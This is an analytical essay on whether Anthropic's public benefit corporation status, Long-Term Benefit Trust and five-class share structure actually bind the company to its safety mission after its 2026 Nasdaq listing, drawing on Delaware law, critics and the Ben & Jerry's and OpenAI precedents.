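# Anthropic's Public Benefit Corporation and Long-Term Benefit Trust as Commitment Devices

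## Why Anthropic needed a commitment, and what it announced in 2023

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside their stockholders' financial interests. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. It has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), at an offer price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026). Anthropic had set up both arrangements years earlier to address doubts about whether it would really give up money for safety, and a valuation of that size makes those doubts harder to dismiss.

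The doubt follows from the company's strategy. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders compared the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, thought it might begin within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. People who believe that could reasonably stay out of the business. Anthropic explained why it had entered when it announced the Trust in September 2023. It said that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable of the day, which are expensive, and that commercial success helps pay for them. It also said that a company that keeps up with its rivals can start a "race to the top", in which they compete to be safer.

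Some evidence supports that last step. In 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety tests to levels of capability. Two rival labs adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026).

Every step of the argument is also a reason to grow, so from the outside, a company sincerely following this strategy looks a lot like one that wants to be big. The two would act differently only when safety and revenue conflict. If Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model in such a conflict, its place at the frontier benefits the world, but otherwise Anthropic has added one more competitor to the race that worried its founders.

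The founders can point to their conduct. In their letter to investors, which Gadinis quotes, they say Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." That is real evidence, but it comes from the founders themselves, in a document meant to sell shares, and it covers only the people in charge now and the stakes they have faced so far. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The AP article, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), notes that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The words had no legal force, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning them.

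Anthropic needs a commitment device, which is an arrangement by which someone limits their own later choices so that others can rely on a promise. A smoker makes one when he hands a friend $1,000 to keep if he ever smokes again. It works because losing the money would hurt, the friend will notice the smell, and the friend already holds the cash. Without any one of these, the smoker has only made a promise. The same three tests apply to a company, namely whether breaking the promise would hurt it, whether outsiders can see a breach, and whether someone can enforce the promise.

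### The public benefit corporation, rule by rule

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, authorized PBCs in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. Those already listed include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and all are far smaller than Anthropic.

The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Section 362 requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which means a good effect, or a reduced bad one, on someone other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. Anthropic's charter names "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", to be pursued "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose is broad enough that a board could use it to defend either releasing a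 model or holding it back.

The central duty is in section 365(a), which requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The section assigns no weights to these, so a board could claim to have balanced them whether it gave safety 90% of the weight or 10%.

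In 2023 Anthropic described this rule as "legal latitude". In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance". The 2026 wording follows the text of section 365(a) more closely, but "legal latitude" better describes how the duty works in practice, because of what comes next in the section.

Section 365(b) protects directors in two ways. First, they owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is harmed by the company's conduct. A member of the public therefore cannot sue Anthropic's directors for balancing badly, even if the decision hurt them, though they may have other claims against the company, such as for an injury caused by a product. Second, a director's decision about the balance satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders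 if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise.

Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, the facts measured by those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards and also makes the assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have it certified by an outside party unless its charter or bylaws require it. A listed company will struggle to keep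 a statement to its stockholders private, so Anthropic's will probably reach the public anyway. It is less certain that readers could detect a breach from it. Sections 364 and 366(a) only require stock certificates and notices of stockholder meetings to state that the company is a PBC.

Delaware law has made it easier for a PBC to drop its public purpose. The Delaware General Assembly included special votes and appraisal rights in the 2013 act. An appraisal right entitles an objecting stockholder to payment for their shares at a value set by a court. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that section 363 still had the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights" in 2017. Amendments in 2020 removed these provisions, and section 363 now concerns only mergers with certain nonprofits. Under section 361, the general corporation law fills any gap in the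 PBC rules, so a company can drop its public purpose by amending its charter as an ordinary company would, with a board resolution and a stockholder vote. The PBC form alone therefore does not make the promise hard to break, which depends on who controls the board and the vote.

### What a lawsuit could achieve

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty in court. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For Anthropic, 2% would be about $30 billion of stock, so the $2 million threshold applies. At the offer price of $83 a share, which Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18, that is about 24,100 shares, or one in every 750,000. A small pension fund or one rich individual could own that many. The number of shares required changes with the share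 price, because the section uses the market value on the day the plaintiffs file.

For a shareholder, getting into court is easier than pleading a viable claim. Suppose a competitor is about to release a model, and Anthropic's board votes to release its own against the advice of its safety staff. A fund with 24,100 shares sues. It must plead facts showing that section 365(b) does not protect the directors' decision. There has been a precedent on such pleadings since July 2026.

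The case is *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, decided on July 29. MPower, a PBC that finances student loans, was running short of cash. A committee of its directors approved a rescue by two lenders who already owned about a quarter of the stock and could end up with nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, but the court dismissed the suit. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its efforts on price, although PBC directors must inform themselves about three interests. The court read the "sound judgment" condition as a bar on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing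 in exchange, and this deal wasn't waste because MPower got a loan.

The fund would very probably lose its imaginary suit against Anthropic if a court followed the same steps. The directors read the safety staff's warning, so they were informed. They own stock, but that is not enough to make them conflicted. The release brings in revenue, so it is not waste.

Its chances improve if the directors never looked at the warning, because it can then argue that they were uninformed about the people the model might harm. Even that argument is untested. The MPower plaintiffs failed because they complained about price alone, so the court did not have to decide whether a complaint about safety alone could succeed. Boards can also leave little room for the argument by keeping records. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises them to record in their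 minutes that they considered each of the three interests.

Even if the fund won, the directors would probably not have to pay damages. Corporate charters commonly free directors from damages for careless but not disloyal decisions, and the court suggested that such a clause would have protected MPower's committee, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. If Anthropic's charter has the usual clause, the fund could realistically hope to obtain internal documents, cause some embarrassment, and perhaps win an order halting the decision until the board had properly informed itself. After considering the warning, the board could still release the model.

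The form does much more for directors who want to put safety first. If the board held the model back and a hedge fund sued over the lost profits, Section 365(b) would protect the board just as well. Delaware judges also defer a good deal to an ordinary company's directors on day-to-day decisions, so the form matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. Gadinis told the AP that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public square, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. *Drakes Landing* establishes that PBC directors have no such duty to maximize the price, although a court may still examine whether they balanced competing interests reasonably.

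So the PBC form lets a willing board keep Anthropic's promise, and gives almost nobody the means to make an unwilling one do so.

### The Trust as Anthropic announced it

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that boards are pushed toward stockholders' financial interests because stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and because companies often pay directors in shares. PBC status does not make directors accountable to anyone else, it added. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract with Anthropic and so cannot. Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large, for good or ill, so it gave the power to choose directors to people with no financial stake in the company.

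Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first major funding round, the Series A, in 2021, two years before it announced the Trust. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers and academics look for flaws in the design. When the Series C round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors and entitles it to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. It is a means of control and carries almost no financial claim. The same round also gave Series C and later investors a board seat to fill.

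The Trust is legally a purpose trust. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the donor's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a goal instead, and this one has the same goal as Anthropic's charter. Because it has no beneficiaries, someone else needs the right to hold the trustees to that goal. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the Trust Agreement gives this right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but again not to the public. The company and its stockholders are the parties whose financial interests the Trust is supposed to counterbalance.

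The public could not read the Trust Agreement either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in October 2026, shortly before the company filed to go public, that the agreement was still unpublished. For the Trust's first three years, then, an outsider who suspected a breach had no text to check it against.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

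- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer data.

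The trustees do not run Anthropic or vote on whether to release a model. They influence the company through its directors. A director whom the Trust elected and could remove has a reason to care what the trustees think, which Delaware law does not provide. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It had in mind rarer and larger questions, such as whether its leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

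The Trust's power would grow in stages. It would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, and in any event would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted room to correct it, which is also why it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. At first, the Trust's one director could argue and warn but not outvote the rest of the board. The 2023 announcement was therefore mostly a promise about a later board, though it set a deadline and anyone could check whether Anthropic had met it by counting the seats.

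## The case that the structure binds Anthropic, and the cases against it

By October 2026, the Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, as loops found in the company's charter. The lawyers who designed the Trust think the arrangement commits the company to its mission. Critics think others can undo it too easily for it to be a real commitment. Two Harvard scholars worry instead that people with the power to override investors can damage both a company and their own cause.

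### The designers' case

Morley and colleagues make the fullest legal case that the structure binds Anthropic, but they are not neutral, because they designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. John Morley teaches law at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, which Anthropic also lists among the counsel on its 2026 registration statement. Their article is good evidence of what the designers intended but weaker evidence that the design will work.

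Anthropic's founders believed that AI companies did not yet face the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies, so the company would have to constrain itself. PBC status lets directors put the mission first, but only stockholders can insist on it. The designers took two powers that stockholders already have, electing and removing directors, and gave them to people with no financial stake in the company, rather than trying to give the public a new right to sue. Anthropic called the result "a different kind of stockholder".

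If Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model before the safety tests are finished, a director whom the Trust elected may lose their seat for agreeing, whereas at an ordinary company, stockholders who want the revenue may remove a director who objects.

Defenders can add that investors knew about the Trust when they invested. The plan for it dates from the first major funding round, and Anthropic gave later investors a board seat. They kept investing, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Someone who buys into a company knowing that others will choose most of its board has little ground to complain when they do. But the investors also knew that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust, so their willingness to invest may only show that they didn't fear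 it much.

Anthropic wanted its experiment with the Trust to be "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", but thought that people rarely get such a design right on the first try. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but as a "failsafe" it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without them. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have learned more and the stakes would be higher. In 2023 the company was not ready to recommend the design to anyone else.

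The failsafe provides an outside check on the trustees, who choose their own successors. Without one, a foolish or captured group could perpetuate itself. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). But the strength of a revisable commitment depends on how hard it is to revise, and in 2023 Anthropic did not say how large a majority a revision would require.

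### The case that the Trust is too weak

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, built the sceptical case on that omission in 2024. He started with the failsafe, which lets stockholders overrule the trustees. Stockholders might never need to use it, because trustees who know they can be stripped of power may avoid doing anything stockholders dislike. Nothing published since has shown that stockholders lack this power. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contains no stockholder override, and even converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock requires the Trust's consent, so any override had to be in the Trust Agreement or another contract.

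He also pointed out that outsiders did not know how large the required majority was or who could assemble it. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough stock. Later disclosures changed this premise the most. Anthropic's October 2026 filing showed that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, so a pact between two technology companies is no longer the obvious threat. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes the arrangement as insulating the company from investor pressure.

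Another of his complaints no longer applies. In 2024 Anthropic had not said whether the Trust had elected the director it was due to elect the previous autumn, or who was on the board and the Trust. By 2026 the names of the directors and trustees were public.

His objection to the secrecy of the contracts remained valid for longer. In early October 2026, loops could read neither the Trust Agreement nor the Voting Agreement, a second contract to which the Trust appears to be a party. The Voting Agreement might require the Trust to choose directors in a particular way.

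Stein-Perlman concluded that what Anthropic had published was consistent with a Trust that stockholders could overrule at will, and that the company had not shown that trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. He also inferred that Anthropic was keeping the terms private because they would look bad, since publishing them would be so easy. That inference is the weakest part of the argument, because companies keep many harmless contracts private. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, though, because outsiders can't rely on terms they have never seen. He did accept some check on the trustees, since someone might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

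Mowshowitz read the filing two days after Anthropic made it public and worried about the founders. He concluded that they would largely run Anthropic for as long as they held their Class F share, and that together with the employees they could overrule the Trust. If he is right, some of the power to undo the commitment belongs to the people whose future choices it is supposed to limit.

If outside investors want to push safety aside, founders who care about it can block them, and the Trust is safer than Stein-Perlman feared. If the founders themselves change their minds, perhaps because a rival is about to overtake them, the trustees may not be able to hold them to their earlier view. The founders would still have to persuade the employees, which offers some protection, though employees also own stock and may have the same financial incentives.

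Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who are good at supervising a large company may be well suited to keeping it solvent, honest and well managed, but still be reluctant to hold back a profitable model because of a disputed risk.

Several corporate-law scholars are sceptical for a different, financial reason. Fried and Reiter (2026) survey their work in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* before making a different argument. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and Lucian Bebchuk argued in 2020 that directors favour shareholders because investors appoint them and often tie their pay to the share price. The Trust removes the first pressure for the directors it elects. The second can remain, because the rule against having a financial stake applies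 to trustees and Delaware law lets directors own stock.

In 2023 Tallarita added that AI companies need enormous amounts of cash. Writing about OpenAI, he predicted that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Gad Weiss, another legal scholar, identified some of the ways the profit motive could prevail. Venture investors who pay in instalments can threaten to withhold the next one, and a founder the company can't do without can resist safety measures he dislikes.

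Anthropic's finances strengthen the argument. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A director deciding whether to delay a model for a year would also consider how to pay those bills, and that could influence the vote even if nobody threatened the Trust.

The best reply is that a commitment can be useful even if it can be broken. If trustees were warning of a catastrophe, a majority of stockholders would have to overrule them while employees, customers and regulators watched. Fried and Reiter think stockholders might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Such reluctance would make the promise harder to break, provided the trustees were willing to make the dispute public.

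### The case that guardians can defeat their own purpose

Fried and Reiter call people in the trustees' position "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission, choose their own successors, and in the strongest version answer to nobody. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much and cause "double trouble", harming investors and achieving the opposite of their mission. Fried and Reiter find only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these companies' disputes.

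When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, while the independent directors were responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity. For two decades the two sides mostly settled their disputes in private. According to the directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected.

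In July 2021 the directors moved, over Unilever's objection, to end sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the 1967 borders, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the company soon lost almost $10 billion in market value. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by the licensee, giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory for as long as he wished.

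The financial harm is harder to attribute to the boycott than the paper's summary suggests. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott announcement. Fried and Reiter also list the later departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the Reuters headline they cite mentions a "GSK debacle" (a failed takeover bid) and the arrival of an activist investor. The damage to the directors' own cause is much clearer.

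*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It treats an unchecked parent company as the danger and argues that the subsidiary's mission needed more protection. The facts give this reading some support. The directors could start a boycott, but Unilever could still hand the business to the man they were boycotting. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's next owner imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Fried and Reiter reply that the directors are contesting the new rules in court, and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if no one could remove them, but the directors still had too little power to win the fight they started.

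OpenAI's directors had more power than Anthropic's to put the mission ahead of investors. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that fully controlled the business, and they apparently had no duty to its investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit arm, learned of the dismissal minutes beforehand. When an executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

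Within three days, about 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned the next day, and all but one of the other directors from before his dismissal left the board. Some of the researchers most concerned with safety later founded companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it overall.

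The relevance of this precedent depends on why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter say only that safety was apparently part of the reason. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. If the review is right, the episode is a poor example of guardians pursuing their mission too zealously. But the two explanations overlap, because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive says will struggle to oversee safety.

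The reversal of Altman's firing at OpenAI also weakens the argument that investors are bound because they accepted the terms. OpenAI had advised its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that the mission came before profit. When the board acted on that principle, several investors still campaigned for Altman's return. They had no legal power to remove the directors, but they didn't need it because nine in ten employees were ready to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if its staff sided with management, regardless of the trustees' powers under the Trust Agreement.

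### Why one side's safeguard is the other's defect

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely to suffer such a collapse. Its trustees are supposed to weigh profit along with the mission, so they never have to ignore investors. They also elect only a majority of the board. Under the charter in force in early 2026, some decisions could require either the consent of a director chosen by investors or 61% of the directors' votes, and the Trust's four seats out of seven come to 57%, short of that threshold. loops found that the September charter had dropped this rule, though an unpublished agreement with investors probably still gives their director some powers.

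Fried and Reiter consider the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", the most important difference. They expect it to work mainly by deterrence, because trustees who know that stockholders can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions. They also expect that stockholders will seldom want to dismiss trustees who are protecting humanity from a real danger. Fried told Gioino that guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

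The argument works well when everyone can tell whether the trustees are responding to a real danger or being unreasonable. But suppose Anthropic's safety staff put the chance of a disaster at 5%, and the directors whom the Trust elected delay a model for six months. A rival releases a similar model, nothing terrible happens in the first few weeks, and Anthropic's shares lose half their value. Stockholders who had lost billions of dollars would have a strong motive to decide that the trustees were being unreasonable. Anthropic created the Trust for decisions roughly like this one, and the evidence will probably be disputed when they arise.

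Stein-Perlman largely agrees with Fried and Reiter that the failsafe will make trustees hold back for fear of losing their power. Fried and Reiter think this restraint protects investors, and perhaps the mission, from a reckless board, while Stein-Perlman thinks it may leave the public with trustees who can act only when stockholders don't mind. Fried and Reiter accept that the failsafe makes trustees less able to achieve their mission. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do society much good, because rivals without guardians would rush to take up any profitable projects those companies abandoned, whereas Anthropic hopes to start a race to the top.

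The stock market listing has complicated Fried and Reiter's argument. In May 2026 they assumed that investors controlled the switch, and they expected a listing to dilute the founders' stakes and weaken any ability the founders had to block its use. Anthropic instead gave the founders a share with 50.1% of the general vote. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, founders and employees can now use the switch together, and outside investors have less of the protection that made the design attractive to Fried and Reiter.

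Three companies are also very few to generalize from. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk because the trust and foundation that control them depend on company profits, and Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors. The exclusions are sensible, but they leave two failures and one company that has never had an open conflict. Ben & Jerry's went about twenty years without a public rupture. The two failures show that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but give almost no evidence of how often they would. Fried acknowledged that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

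The disagreement is about who can overrule the Trust and whether the trustees would ever act against Anthropic's commercial interest. The designers said a supermajority of stockholders could overrule it, Stein-Perlman feared a handful of large investors could, and Mowshowitz points to the founders and employees. That power hardly matters if the trustees would never act against the company's commercial interest. Tallarita's work gives reasons to expect that they wouldn't, while Fried and Reiter worry that some future group of trustees might do so recklessly.

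## Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic has to file a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with Delaware. An early version, quoted by Stein-Perlman in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), gave stockholders two ways to change the Trust's position. One required the agreement of a majority of the founders, a majority of the Series A preferred stockholders, and 75% of the other voting preferred stockholders. The other required 85% of all votes counted together, excluding the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock.

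The founders could block the three-group route alone. To block the 85% route, they and their allies needed more than 15% of the votes. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the seven co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Together, that is about 9% of the company. Their share of the votes was larger, because non-voting stock didn't count, and may have been close to the 15% they needed.

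Stein-Perlman wasn't sure this was the "failsafe" Anthropic had described in 2023, and thought the company might have meant the Trust Agreement instead. If this was the failsafe, he wrote, Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading". The Financial Times reported in 2026 that 85% of the voting power was enough to remove the Trust.

The September 2026 charter had no rule for ending the Trust against the trustees' wishes. Converting the Class T stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stockholders, so any such power had to be in a contract. In early October, loops presumed that the Trust Agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

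Anthropic published the agreement less than three weeks later, with its registration statement of October 26. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The filing answers the complaint about secrecy for the main document.

It is still unclear whether the 85% rule survived the listing, but the published agreement should settle this. The three-group route almost certainly did not survive word for word, because it relied on votes by preferred stock, and Anthropic now describes five classes of common stock. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which also suggests a new formula. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock to go away or end up with someone who doesn't share its mission. According to the Reuters story on KSL, the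 company's reason is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without the Trust, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but almost nobody could enforce that duty.

Even an unchanged 85% rule would work differently today. If the founders' new share counts toward the total, all the other voting stockholders together have 49.9%, which is 35 points short of what they would need to end the Trust without the founders. The founders, with 50.1%, would need about seven in ten of the remaining votes, some of which they already own, so they could not end it without many of the investors. If Mowshowitz is right that employees can take the investors' place, the founders would not need those investors.

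### Five classes of stock

Two days before trading began, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its cover describes the share classes in nearly the same words as the October version. Lichtenberg and Rijo add details about how some of the classes end.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full | Nothing; it does not convert into another class |
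| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | None | The holder joins a competitor |
| F | A limited liability company (LLC) that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | None | Fewer than three co-founders remain in the LLC for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | It generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated party buys it |
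| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with an extra approval for one seat | None | No expiry date; the September charter required the Trust's consent to convert it |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how much new stock Anthropic issues. At many technology companies, founders have extra votes attached to their own shares and lose influence as they sell. Lichtenberg notes that an Anthropic co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have the same say over the Class F vote.

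The co-founders have to agree among themselves how to use the Class F votes. If three of them favor one candidate for the board, three favor another, and the seventh abstains, there is no majority, and the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A stockholders prefer the first candidate by 60% to 40%, the result is also 60% to 40%. A split among the co-founders therefore gives the decision to Class A stockholders, and the Trust gains nothing from it. The co-founders vote in that contest too, through their own Class A shares, and Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also has irrevocable rights to vote shares owned by two charities.

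As founders leave, fewer people control the share. If a majority of the remaining members is enough, then once only three are left, two of them could decide how to vote it. After the share ends, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought most of the Class A stock would then need several elections to win those seats, and the Trust's directors would still be a majority of the board.

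After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but their Class N shares have no general vote. Neither do the shares that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Public investors get votes, but not many, because the offering covered 1.127 billion Class A shares, according to Anthropic's announcement, which is about 6% of the company.

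A large partner without a vote can still put pressure on Anthropic through contracts that make safety expensive. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published version. If the board held back a profitable model, Anthropic might miss a target and find some of that money harder to get. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

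### Who controls the seven seats

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders have more than half of the general vote, so in effect they choose all three whenever most of them agree.

One of the four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. A board committee can apparently refuse the Trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and send the matter to a vote of employees. This would be one of the few matters on which holders of Class E stock vote. The Trust can therefore fill or empty only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

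The founders also have three. Whoever holds the seventh seat can decide any question on which the two sides split cleanly.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. The trustees would mostly have to do this through directors. They have a right to advance notice of major steps, which loops found includes notice of the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but this helps only if four directors are willing to act on it.

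If the trustees decide that the chief executive is taking unacceptable risks and should go, they cannot dismiss him themselves. The board has to do it, with four votes out of seven. If the founders' three directors support him, all four of the Trust's directors must vote against him to remove him. The founders' 50.1% cannot block the dismissal, because stockholders don't vote on who runs the company.

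If one of the Trust's four directors sides with the chief executive, the motion to remove him fails by four votes to three. He might have to abstain because the vote concerns his own job, but the vote would then be three to three, and a tied motion also fails.

The trustees' next step depends on which seat the dissenting director holds. If it is one of the three seats they control alone, they can remove the director, elect someone who shares their view, and ask the board to vote again. If it is the seat that requires extra approval, the committee can object, and the employees may end up deciding. Disagreeing with the trustees about the chief executive would probably not count as cause for removal. With a dissenter in that seat, the Trust can replace the chief executive only if the committee or a majority of the staff goes along with it.

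Winning the vote might not end the dispute either. The co-founders would still have their Class F share, and unless the LLC's rules exclude a dismissed founder, he could help choose three directors and be one of them. Employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, though anyone who left for a competitor would lose their Class E stock.

A vacancy also weakens the Trust. When one of the four board seats it fills is empty, it has at most three directors against the founders' three, and under the September charter the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but probably not in a vote on whether to release a model. If the listing charter kept this rule, the trustees could lose control of such a decision just by being slow to fill a seat. In early October, loops found one of the four seats empty.

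The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group controls the election of most directors. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Zinner reports that trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. It also seems likely to be the committee that can object over the seventh seat. If so, the Trust's majority allows a founder to help decide whether to challenge the Trust.

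### What still binds the founders

Anthropic justifies the founders' share mainly as protection against outside investors who might push the company off course. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from such pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. The company then asked its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. In its filing, Anthropic called the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

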